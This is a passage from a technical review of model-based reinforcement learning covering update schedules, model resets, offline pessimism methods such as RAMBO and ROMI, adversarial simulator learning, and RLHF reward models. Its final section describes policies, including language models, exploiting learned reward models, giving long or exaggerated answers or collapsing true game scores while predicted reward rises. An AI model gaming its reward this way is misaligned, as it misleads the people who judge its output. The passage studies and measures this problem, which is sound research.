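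The results on simulated robots are better evidence that timing matters. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks, DUTD averaged one update per 5.8 steps, slightly fewer updates than the default of one per 5, yet it matched or beat the default on every task. It updated the model very often at the start, then stayed close to one update per 5 steps on most tasks. The early log is small and easy to overfit, but presumably a network that has barely learned to predict images gains so much from each update that underfitting is the bigger problem.

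DUTD also made the choice of learning rate less critical. When Dorka and colleagues used a learning rate about three times higher or lower than normal, DreamerV2 performed worse with its fixed interval, and much worse on some tasks. It performed considerably better with DUTD.

### Resetting an overfit model

Better timing of the updates helps prevent overfitting, but a network that has already overfit its early data may have trouble learning from later data. Researchers call this the primacy bias. In model-free reinforcement learning, a known remedy is to reset the agent's networks periodically while keeping the data.

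Qiao, Lyu and Li (2024), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, tried this remedy on the hopper task. With 32 policy updates per real step, resetting the agent greatly improved SAC but made MBPO worse. They then changed the two update ratios in MBPO separately, with five runs per setting:

| What changed | Effect on real return |
| --- | --- |
| Model retrained every 125 steps instead of every 250 | hardly any |
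| Model retrained every 50 or every 25 steps | clearly lower |
| Policy updates per real step raised from 1 in stages to 40 | higher |
| Policy updates per real step raised to 80 | starts to fall |

In MBPO, then, overfitting of the model was the more serious problem. Qiao and colleagues explain that the policy trains on a very large number of predicted transitions, whose noise also makes them harder to memorise, whereas the model has only the real data. (By overfitting of the agent they mean that its networks memorise early training data. An agent that exploits a wrong model is a different problem, and the table doesn't measure it.)

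The model overfits even though MBPO stops each training session when the held-out error stops falling. One possible reason is that MBPO, as Lai and colleagues describe it, creates a new held-out set each time it trains a model. If the network keeps its weights between sessions and the new set contains old training data, the error on that set will look too low. DUTD avoids this by never training on its held-out episodes.

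Qiao and colleagues also tested whether bad data explained the overfit runs' poor results. They took the poor policy from a run with ten times the normal retraining rate and used it, instead of random actions, to fill the initial log of a new run with the same settings. The new run learned faster and ended with a higher return, and its model was more accurate. The poor policy's data were good enough to train a fresh model, so the old model had trouble learning from them.

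Their remedy is to reset the model but not the agent. In MBPO, they give new random weights to the last two of the model's four hidden layers every 20,000 real steps. They keep the earlier layers, which probably contain general features of the task that the model can reuse. At ten times the normal retraining rate, resets clearly improved the return on three of four simulated robots and made no difference on the fourth, the half-cheetah. The reset model was also more accurate later in training, including on data from a separately trained SAC agent.

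Resets give almost no benefit when the retraining rate is well chosen. For DreamerV2 on 20 Control Suite tasks, with the best rate for each method, resets raised the average score of the middle half of the runs only from 762 to 783, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Resets also helped less with larger ensembles. They therefore mostly protect against excessive retraining, a limitation that Qiao and colleagues acknowledge.

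### Learned and event-triggered schedules

While DUTD adjusts one setting with a simple rule, Lai and colleagues' AutoMBPO trains a second agent to adjust several MBPO settings during the run. At regular intervals, this controller decides whether to retrain the model and can raise or lower the number of policy updates, the rollout length and the share of real data in the policy's training. It bases these decisions on measurements such as the amount of real data, the model's held-out error, how much the policy has changed, and the policy's recent return in the real environment. Each episode for the controller is a full MBPO training run, and the reward is the MBPO policy's return.

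AutoMBPO beat the original settings on all six simulated robots, with ten runs each. The controller retrained the model more often for complex robots such as the ant and the humanoid, and made fewer policy updates on the hopper as the policy neared its final performance. On the tasks where the controller could change the rollout length, it lengthened the rollouts almost linearly, much as Janner and colleagues had done by hand.

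On all six robots, the scheduler gradually raised the share of real data in the policy's training, which MBPO keeps at 5%. Lai and colleagues had predicted this from a theoretical bound. When real data are scarce, the policy needs predicted data despite their errors, but it needs them less as real data accumulate. Adjusting this share alone kept much of the improvement on almost all tasks. Adjusting only the number of policy updates helped on the hopper but not on the ant, while adjusting only how often the model was retrained helped on the ant but not on the hopper. A rule that sets only the timing of training can therefore miss much of the improvement.

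The obvious drawback is the extra training. Lai and colleagues trained each controller in advance over repeated MBPO runs, and the comparison includes only the runs that followed. If the aim is to use a physical robot less, training it many times to learn a schedule defeats the purpose. A controller that transferred from one robot to another would be more useful.

Qiao and colleagues compared their resets with AutoMBPO at ten times the normal retraining rate, and resets did better overall. The comparison was hardly fair to AutoMBPO, because with the retraining rate fixed, it could not adjust the setting that was causing the trouble.

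An event-triggered schedule needs no advance training. It updates the model only when a measurement shows that the model has become inaccurate. In the invented run, a threshold of 10 mm for the model's error on the current policy's reaches would have triggered a refit by round 10, before the real success rate fell. Refitting every 15 rounds would have been too late, and refitting every round would have meant many refits for little benefit. *When to Update Your Model* (2022), by Ji, Luo and colleagues, brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning with a method called CMLO, which Qiao and colleagues describe as event-triggered.

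Control engineers have studied the trade-off in a simpler setting, where a machine's physical parameters change during operation. In a simulation in *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (2022), a continuously updated model had a lower average error over the whole run than an event-triggered one. After the trigger detects that the model is inaccurate, the controller must keep using it while collecting data for a new one. The delay is worthwhile only if the new model stays valid for a long time. In co-training the policy keeps changing, so a new model may not stay valid for long.

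### When the false rewards are too low

All of these schedules depend on the model predicting rewards well once it has trained for the right length of time on the right data. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2025) found an exception in MBPO, which had matched or beaten SAC on the OpenAI Gym tasks, the standard benchmark at the time. MBPO failed on 7 of 15 Control Suite tasks, often doing no better than a random policy, although both benchmarks use the same physics engine and include similar robots. Adding any amount of predicted data to SAC's training made the results worse.

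Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the cause, starting with a task in which a humanoid robot has to stand up. They used single-step rollouts, which rule out compounding errors. The model predicted rewards close to zero even for states whose real rewards were clearly positive.

The error came from the way MBPO trains its model. A single network predicts both the change in the state and the reward, and training minimises their combined error. If the state values are much larger than the reward, the reward error hardly affects the total. Suppose the state has 60 components, each with a squared error of 0.1, and the network predicts a reward of 0 instead of 0.5. With a plain squared error, the reward contributes 0.25 to a total of 6.25, or 4%. The network can lower its error more by improving the state predictions slightly than by getting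 the reward right.

The value function then learns from the false rewards. In MBPO, 95% of the value function's training data are predicted transitions. If those have a reward of 0 and the real 5% have a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the value function would settle at about 5 for a robot whose true discounted return is 100. Good actions look hardly better than bad ones, so the policy doesn't improve and the log contains few examples of good behaviour.

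MBPO retrained its model every 250 real steps throughout, but the model still predicted rewards that were too low. Alternation helps by adding real results that the log lacks. Here the log already contained the correct rewards, but training gave them too little weight. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil showed this by gradually replacing the model's MBPO data with data from a successful SAC agent. The predicted rewards were still too low, so more exploration would not have solved the problem. Checking only for predicted returns above the real ones would also have missed this error.

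Rescaling the state and reward targets separately, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the log, removed the underestimation. The humanoid began to improve but still did worse than with SAC. The remaining problem was that the model predicted the change in the state rather than the next state, which is common practice but made its predictions much more uncertain on this task. Alone, rescaling brought modest gains on the seven failed tasks, and predicting the next state directly left performance close to random. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and kept its good results on six Gym tasks.

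The repaired method still fails on two tasks, both involving a hopper whose contact sensor reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. The model represents each prediction as a single bell curve, which fits such a jump poorly. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor from the robot's observations, the method matched SAC at standing but still not at hopping.

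## Can the model be trained to resist exploitation?

All the schedules so far use new real episodes to correct the model. Sometimes the engineers can't collect any, for example because nobody will let a half-trained policy control the physical arm. The 80 recorded reaches are then all the data they will ever have. Researchers call learning from a fixed log like this offline reinforcement learning. Refitting the model to the same log achieves very little, so the engineers have to change either the policy's reward inside the model or the model's training objective.

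### Penalties for uncertainty

The simplest defence leaves the model alone and makes uncertain actions less rewarding. The engineers fit an ensemble, measure how much its predictions disagree, and subtract a multiple of this disagreement u:

penalised reward = predicted reward − c × u

Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two such methods from 2020. MOPO penalises the policy for disagreement within the ensemble, and MOReL ends a rollout once the uncertainty passes a threshold.

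In the earlier example with three actions, suppose the ensemble's predictions for B average 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.9. With c = 2, the penalised reward for B is 0.6, which is below the 1.0 for A, so the policy stays with A. The penalty is the exploration bonus with its sign reversed, and it makes C even harder to discover. Even if the models correctly predicted 1.5 for C, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalty would lower C to 0.9 and the policy would still choose A.

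The penalty also fails when the models share an error. The five models that all overrated the sideways grab predict a success rate of about 70%, and a penalty of twice their spread lowers that only to 68%. This is still above the 60% predicted for the slow grab, so the policy keeps choosing the wrong grab. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) points out that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable, and proposes a method that doesn't need them.

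### Training the model against the policy

Their method, RAMBO, makes the model itself pessimistic. It builds on a theoretical proposal by Uehara and Sun, which treats offline learning as a contest:

choose π to maximise the smallest V(π, M) over all models M that agree closely with the log

V(π, M) is again the return that model M predicts for policy π. Rajeswaran and colleagues' game was cooperative in that the model only had to be accurate, but in this game the model's score improves when the policy's predicted return falls.

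If the real environment is among the models that agree closely with the log, the lowest return those models predict for a policy can't be higher than its real return. A policy that scores well against the worst model in the contest therefore scores at least as well in reality. The final policy's quality is guaranteed only relative to policies whose behaviour the log covers.

Nobody can search through all such models, so Rigter and colleagues train a single ensemble to minimise

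λ V(π, M) − (average log-likelihood of the logged transitions under M)

The second term keeps the model accurate on the log. The first lowers the policy's predicted return, and has free rein wherever the log contains nothing to contradict it. To reduce V(π, M), the program needs its slope with respect to the model's parameters φ:

E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇ log M_φ(s′, r | s, a) ]

This resembles the policy-gradient formula in the first section, except that the policy's probabilities drop out instead of the environment's. The bracket compares the value of one outcome with Q(s, a), the average value of taking that action. Moving against the slope makes better-than-average outcomes less probable. If the model predicts that the sideways grab works 70% of the time, this update shifts some of that probability to a dropped cup.

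The full procedure is short:

1. Fit the model to the log in the usual way.
2. Run the current policy in the current model for 2 or 5 steps, starting from logged states.
3. Update the policy and its value function on a mixture of logged and predicted transitions.
4. Update the model on a batch of logged transitions, for accuracy, and a batch of newly predicted ones, to lower the return. Then go back to step 2.

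In the example with three actions, suppose the log contains only A. The policy moves towards B because the model falsely predicts a reward of 2.4, and the model then lowers that prediction. Once it falls below 1.0, the policy returns to A without ever trying B in the real environment. But the procedure would also lower a correct prediction of 1.5 for C. Without data on an action, it can't tell whether the predicted reward is false or real.

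Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Twelve of them come from three simulated robots (half-cheetah, hopper and a two-legged walker), and six from a four-legged robot in a maze. A random policy scores about 0 on each dataset and an expert about 100. The totals were:

| | Twelve robot datasets | Six maze datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAMBO, best of three settings | 826 ± 34 | 67 ± 15 |
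| RAMBO, setting chosen offline | 786 ± 40 | 38 ± 12 |
| RAMBO without adversarial updates | 694 ± 57 | 46 ± 22 |
| MOReL | 773 | 0 |
| MOPO | 413 | 0 |
| Best method without a model | 767 | 378 |

RAMBO had the highest total on the robots in 2022, but its lead is less secure than it looks in the top row. That row uses the best of three settings for each dataset, and finding the best one requires running the policies in the real environment, which an offline method is supposed to avoid. Rigter and colleagues respond that this is the most common practice, and in the second row they report results for settings chosen by a rule based on the size and stability of the value estimates. With that rule, the lead over MOReL shrinks to 12 points, well within the spread between runs.

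The comparison with the third row also slightly favors adversarial training, because one of the three settings, λ = 0, turns it off. On any dataset where this setting was best, the "adversarial" score is the score without an adversary.

On the datasets that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, most of the other methods beat RAMBO. Rigter and colleagues respond that for data this good, copying the best tenth of the recordings works better than offline reinforcement learning. In the mazes, every model-based method did badly, perhaps because the policies were too aggressive and ran into walls.

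### Hardly any pessimism, or far too much

The adversarial weight λ in those experiments was either 0.0003 or zero. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, tried larger weights. On the half-cheetah data with expert behaviour, RAMBO's value estimates hardly differed between λ = 0 and λ = 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1 they fell to enormous negative numbers, and at 0.1 the gradients exploded and training collapsed. The small difference between λ = 0 and λ = 0.005 is hard to reconcile with the 132 points that separate RAMBO from its version without an adversary, although that total covers twelve datasets and measures returns instead of value estimates.

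Qiao and colleagues blame the fixed weight, which controls the amount of pessimism poorly, and the model's gradient, which pushes predictions towards regions where the value drops sharply. Their replacement, ROMI, sets the pessimism as a distance ξ between states. For each logged transition, it samples states within ξ of the actual next state, finds the one with the lowest value, and trains the model to predict a next state with about that value. Suppose the log shows the gripper closing around the cup, and ξ is 5 mm. If a gripper 5 mm further left would knock the cup over, ROMI trains the model to predict an outcome about as bad.

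Two very different states can have the same value, so a model trained with a loss based only on values may predict an arm position that could never occur, then start the next step from it. ROMI therefore also fits the model to the actual transitions, and a second network learns how much weight to give each transition in that fit. ROMI did significantly better than RAMBO on two collections of offline datasets, and matched or beat other leading methods on the datasets where RAMBO is usually weak. Its bound on the value estimates still includes the model's error on the transitions it generates during rollouts, which nobody can measure from the log.

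Another criticism of RAMBO is that it updates the policy as if the model would stay the same, although the model then changes in response. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes training unstable, doesn't guarantee convergence, and often leads to too much pessimism. In their method, ROMBRL, the policy is the leader and the model the follower, and the policy's update includes an estimate of how the worst-case model would shift in response. Rajeswaran and colleagues left out this part of the gradient. It requires second derivatives of the model's loss, and Chen and colleagues use a matrix identity to reduce the computation. They also adjust λ during training instead of fixing it by hand.

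The convergence guarantee cited for ROMBRL is local, so it applies only to smooth games that start close enough to an equilibrium, which a neural network may not do. In tests, ROMBRL had the best results on twelve D4RL tasks with random noise added to the state changes, and on three simulated tasks of controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor. Without noise, it did better than RAMBO and about as well as the best other methods. A policy can cope with small random disturbances and still depend on one large error in the model, so the tests with noise don't fully measure resistance to exploitation.

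*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports that RAMBO's policy learning was unstable on two datasets with expert behaviour, and that the paper's own method got better results. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly trains a policy and a reward model against each other, which is the subject of the next section.

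### Sending a policy to look for errors

If the engineers can still collect real data, they can correct the errors instead of avoiding them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, reverse the contest. In RAMBO, the model works against the policy. Here, a policy works against the model by looking for behaviour whose return the model gets most wrong, and the model is trained to make that largest gap as small as possible:

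choose M to minimise the largest |V_real(π) − V(π, M)| over all policies π

The vertical bars mean that underestimates count too. In the example with three actions, the largest gap at first is 2.4, for B. After real attempts have corrected B, the largest gap is 1.0, for C, which was never tried under any of the earlier schedules. If the largest gap is small, the model is also safe to optimise against, because the loss from trusting it is at most twice that gap.

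The objective ignores errors that don't affect any return. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A small model trained for accuracy may waste its capacity on the static and predict the rest of the room badly, but their objective doesn't reward predicting the static.

Their first guarantee extends the no-regret argument of Ross and Bagnell. In each round an adversary picks a policy, the model makes its predictions, and its loss is its error on the states and actions that this policy really visits. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average gap between real and predicted return is at most

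γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × √( (E + R) / 2 )

E is the average error of the best single model available, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over the discounted steps of a rollout. R is the average regret. With γ = 0.95, the bound guarantees an average gap of less than 1 in a return of up to 20 only if E + R is below 0.0003. The average also covers only the policies that the adversary picked, so the bound is of little use unless the adversary finds the policies with large gaps.

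Dann and colleagues also argue that fitting a model by likelihood is inefficient for this purpose. In a case they construct, the average regret in total variation distance shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, compared with the square root for a method that minimises this distance directly. Leaving constants aside, the regret after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 for likelihood and 0.01 for the direct method. The case depends on a target that keeps changing. An event usually has a 25% chance but occasionally a 75% chance, and fitting by likelihood gives an average that is never right. A real arm's response to one action in one state doesn't change like that, and Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the disadvantage disappears when all the data come from a single fixed distribution.

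### One-step error as a reward

Finding the worst policy directly would require knowing the real return of every policy. Dann and colleagues replace this search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which they call the Error-MDP. It has the same states, actions and transitions as the real environment, but the reward for each step is the size of the model's error at that step. They measure this error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. Unlike total variation distance, it depends on how far off a prediction is, so a prediction that is 1 mm off has an error of 1 mm.

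The theorem that justifies this is

largest |V_real(π) − V(π, M)| ≤ γ L × (highest possible return in the Error-MDP)

where L is the most that the predicted value can change per unit of distance. Suppose γ = 0.95, the value changes by at most 0.1 per millimetre, and no policy can find errors of more than 0.5 mm per step. The discounted errors then add up to at most 10 mm, and no predicted return is off by more than 0.95.

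The theorem proves only one direction of this relationship, although Dann and colleagues call it a duality and a formal equivalence. The converse fails because a policy can collect large errors that don't matter, such as a badly predicted elbow, or errors that cancel. The bound also requires L to be finite. Their proof that it is finite assumes, roughly, that one step stretches a small difference between two states by a factor of less than 1/γ, or about 1.05 here. Contact breaks this condition because it amplifies small differences.

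In practice, a third network, the critic, estimates the error. Each round works as follows:

1. The sampling policy collects real transitions.
2. The critic learns to give real next states higher scores than predicted ones. A penalty limits how steeply its scores can change, so that the difference in scores approximates the Wasserstein distance.
3. The model learns to make predictions that the critic scores highly.
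4. The sampling policy learns from an equal mixture of the task's reward and the difference in scores.

The policy's objective includes the task's reward because a policy rewarded only for finding errors might spend its time on things like the chaotic tumbling of a robot that has already fallen over. Dann and colleagues also train a second model on the same data by ordinary likelihood and use it as the final simulator, so the critic influences that simulator only through the choice of data.

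### Tests on small control tasks

In the simplest test, an agent crosses a square with a wall down the middle, and a strong wind blows in and around the only gap. A model trained on random movements predicted the wind badly. The critic gave high error scores at the wall and the gap, so the next rounds of sampling concentrated there, and the final model learned the wind's effect.

The headline figure comes from five simulated systems. Dann and colleagues made the initial data deliberately poor in what they call sensitive regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits. They then measured the typical prediction error in those regions, over five runs:

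| System | State dimensions | Likelihood fit | Adversarial method | Error reduced by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm) | 8 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 |
| Hopper | 14 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 |
| Swimmer | 18 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 |
| Half-cheetah | 23 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 |

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the likelihood model was trained only on the biased initial data, while the adversarial method also collected data where the errors were large. Some of the gain would presumably appear with any extra data from the sensitive regions, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained with random extra data. The method also had access to the outcome of any action in any state. On a physical robot, somebody would have to put the arm and the cup into each requested position. For the pendulum, the error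 averaged over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

A second experiment is fairer because both methods got a million real steps on each task. The baseline collected its data with a policy trained only to earn the task's reward, and fitted the model by likelihood. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy only in each finished simulator and tested it in the real environment (itself a hand-written simulation). With their simulator, the new policy came close to the best possible return on all four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching with a two-jointed arm. With the baseline's simulator, it failed on three of the four. A policy that only earns reward soon stops making mistakes, so its data probably contains little about the states that a new policy visits early in training. The experiment doesn't show whether a simpler way of exploring,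 such as a bonus for disagreement in an ensemble, would have worked as well.

These are small problems, with episodes of 200 steps and networks of a few hundred units per layer. A million steps is also a lot of real data for balancing a pole, about 14 hours at 20 steps per second. MBPO needed 300,000 steps for the much harder ant, though it was training a single policy rather than a simulator for others to use. Dann and colleagues reply that their method uses extra computation to collect each real sample where the model is weak, and that earlier data can be reweighted and reused. But they assume that someone can keep collecting real data while the simulator is being trained.

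They also tested stability, since training a model against a critic is known to diverge or cycle. On the hopper, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077 when they limited the weight of any actively chosen sample to 3, and 0.119 with a limit of 10, where it also varied more between runs. The error for the likelihood fit was 0.140. Their convergence proof covers the average of all the models over the run and assumes no-regret learning, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

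The critic itself can be wrong. Dann and colleagues argue that the method corrects such errors, because a false alarm sends the sampling policy to the place where it occurred, and the real data collected there then lower the score. This works for false alarms, but where the critic's score is too low, the sampling policy has no extra reason to go, much as the policy in the three-action example had no reason to try C.

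### Asking which prediction looks real

RENEW gets its corrections from human judgement instead of real episodes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues reason that almost anybody can see that a robot shouldn't pass through a wall, even if they couldn't operate the robot. The judge sees two predicted transitions and picks the one that looks more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism because, in the maze where the model allows a shortcut through the wall, a judge asked to pick the better route might well choose the shortcut and reinforce the error.

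The answers train the environment model directly, without a reward model in between. If the model gives the two transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, the method takes the chance that the judge prefers the first to be

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that the agent passes through the wall and a 30% chance that it stops there. The formula then gives only a 33% chance that the judge prefers stopping. When the judge chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through. To avoid wasting questions, RENEW mostly picks starting states where the predictions of an ensemble of three models differ, and it measures the differences again after each round.

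The experiments used no human judges. A program that knew the true dynamics always picked the prediction closer to the truth. With 1,600 answers, the share of correctly predicted transitions changed as follows:

| Maze size | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

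At five seconds per answer, 1,600 answers would take a person a little over two hours. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, 100,000 evenly spread questions made the model slightly worse, apparently because the updates overwrote what it had already learned. RENEW reduced the error by about a third. Training a model from scratch in the same game took a million answers to reach roughly the accuracy that 1,000 recorded transitions gave.

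RENEW again depends on uncertainty estimates. When each question compared two predictions, evenly spread questions gave a lower error than RENEW on two simple tasks with continuous states, a car on a hill and a two-part pendulum. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that disagreement in an ensemble is a noisier sign of error in continuous states than in a grid.

They target only blatant violations of physics, and many exploitable errors aren't blatant. A sideways grab that picks up the cup looks realistic because some real sideways grabs succeed. The model is wrong because it predicts success 70% of the time instead of 40%, and no single comparison shows that. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction error and uncertainty but never trained a policy in the repaired models, so we don't yet know how many false rewards such a policy would still find.

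## Does retraining also protect a learned reward model?

Retraining protects a reward model much as it protects an environment model, but only against errors that the judge can recognise. The judge is usually a person who sees two answers, or two short videos of the agent, and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward model fitted to these choices.

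### What carries over and what doesn't

Most reward models turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. If R(y₁) and R(y₂) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(R(y₂) − R(y₁)))

With scores of 2 and 1, that chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

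A learned reward model is prone to false rewards for the same reasons as a learned environment. It is trained on a finite set of comparisons, and the policy moves away from the answers that the judge compared. If longer answers were better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the typical results as repetitive, overly long or stylistically exaggerated answers that people rate poorly. These are cases of reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, though the reverse is not always possible.

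Learning only the reward largely avoids compounding errors, since a rollout no longer depends on predicted states. But the ground truth needed for retraining is harder to get. A robot's log shows when the arm drops a cup, while someone has to read a language model's advice to notice that it is bad. That person has to be paid, may choose differently the next day, and can be fooled.

### Early experiments with games and simulated robots

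Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, avoided collecting all the comparisons in advance. They ran three processes in parallel, none of which waited for the others:

1. The policy acts in the environment and trains on the predicted reward.
2. A person compares pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.

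They also guarded against overfitting. Their reward model was a small ensemble, and they held out about 37% of the comparisons from each network's training data. The program adjusted the penalty on large weights to keep the error on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward after 700 human comparisons per task. People took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour.

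To test whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, and their number stayed the same. The agents did poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. Presumably an untrained player loses most of its points, so the early clips showed a lot about losing and very little about winning.

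A year later, Borja Ibarz (not the Ibarz of the robotics review cited earlier), Leike and colleagues (2018) tested whether a finished reward model is safe to reuse, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert. The full schedule had 500 comparisons between clips at the start and another 6,300 spread over training. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's score.

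For each game, they then froze the final reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside their reward models, although starting with a trained reward model might be expected to speed up learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

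The collapse probably happened because the comparisons corrected only the errors that the first agent had found, and the new agent found others. A general lack of data can't explain it, because the frozen reward models had learned from all 6,800 comparisons. A reward model that worked in one training run may therefore not work in the next.

Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When the agent and reward model trained together, the score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, but the score recovered once the exploit was common enough to appear in the comparisons. This result is encouraging, but the judge in these runs was a program that almost never made mistakes.

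### The rise and fall of true quality

These experiments show that a fixed reward model can fail, but not how much optimisation it can withstand before it does. Measuring this with people would require a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a synthetic judge, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores they defined as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the judge's choices. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and used the judge to score the language model's answers.

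They optimised the answers using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With both methods, the true score first rises and then falls as optimisation continues, while the predicted score keeps rising. This decline in the true score is called overoptimisation.

To measure how far optimisation has gone, Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original policy and the optimised one, which is 0 if nothing has changed. With d as its square root, the gain in true score is

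best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes the later damage. For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 0.74 when the divergence is about 55 and returns to zero at about 400.

The formulas are fits to data and don't follow from a theory. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it still held for n up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

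Larger reward models have a smaller β, which can move the peak a lot. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.08 moves the peak from a divergence of 55 to 245 and raises the gain from 0.74 to 1.25. More comparisons also help. Using four times as many improved the true score substantially, while training four times on the same ones didn't change it. Below about 2,000 comparisons, even the larger reward models barely did better than chance.

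Two other results are less intuitive. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy wasn't better at exploiting the reward model. A penalty on divergence, a standard safeguard in RLHF, only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the true score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

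The optimiser's curse explains only part of the curve. If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would rise more slowly than the predicted one but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to distribution shift, as in the example of answer length.

### Later measurements

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers to a reference answer, and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the results. The error of the fit was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent the share of preferred answers from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

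The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also cites work on reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. These did better on validation tasks than reward models that only gave an answer, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them. Held-out accuracy is evidently as poor a predictor of how well a reward model holds up in training as it was for environment models.

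Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the policy can learn about at most 2M answers. If the quality of answers is normally distributed, the best of 2M is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. This is the same expected maximum as in the optimiser's curse, but here it limits real improvement. The gain is also limited by how far the policy moves, which K measures. Once K exceeds log M, further training can't gain anything more from the comparisons and can only pick up errors.

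This makes comparisons a very weak remedy. Going from a thousand to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a synthetic judge of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M without the root explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely separates the two, although tests with the larger reward models favour the root. (At a minute per comparison, 300,000 comparisons would take a person 5,000 hours, so it is easy to see why nobody ran this with people.)

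The rule covers comparisons chosen in advance among answers from a fixed policy. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, and they leave comparisons collected during training to future work.

### Retraining in rounds

For language models, developers often retrain the reward model in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of answers to prompts, the judge compares them, a new reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy then trains on the new reward model.

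Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this should help. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in every round, the gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the invented values from before, the true score would change as follows:

| Divergence from the original policy | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
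| 10 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 1.23 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 2.46 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 2.78 |

More rounds of retraining postpone the decline and raise the peak, but at any given divergence each round adds less than the one before. The fourth adds about 40% as much as the second. Retraining doesn't change α, so by this formula it can't remove the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

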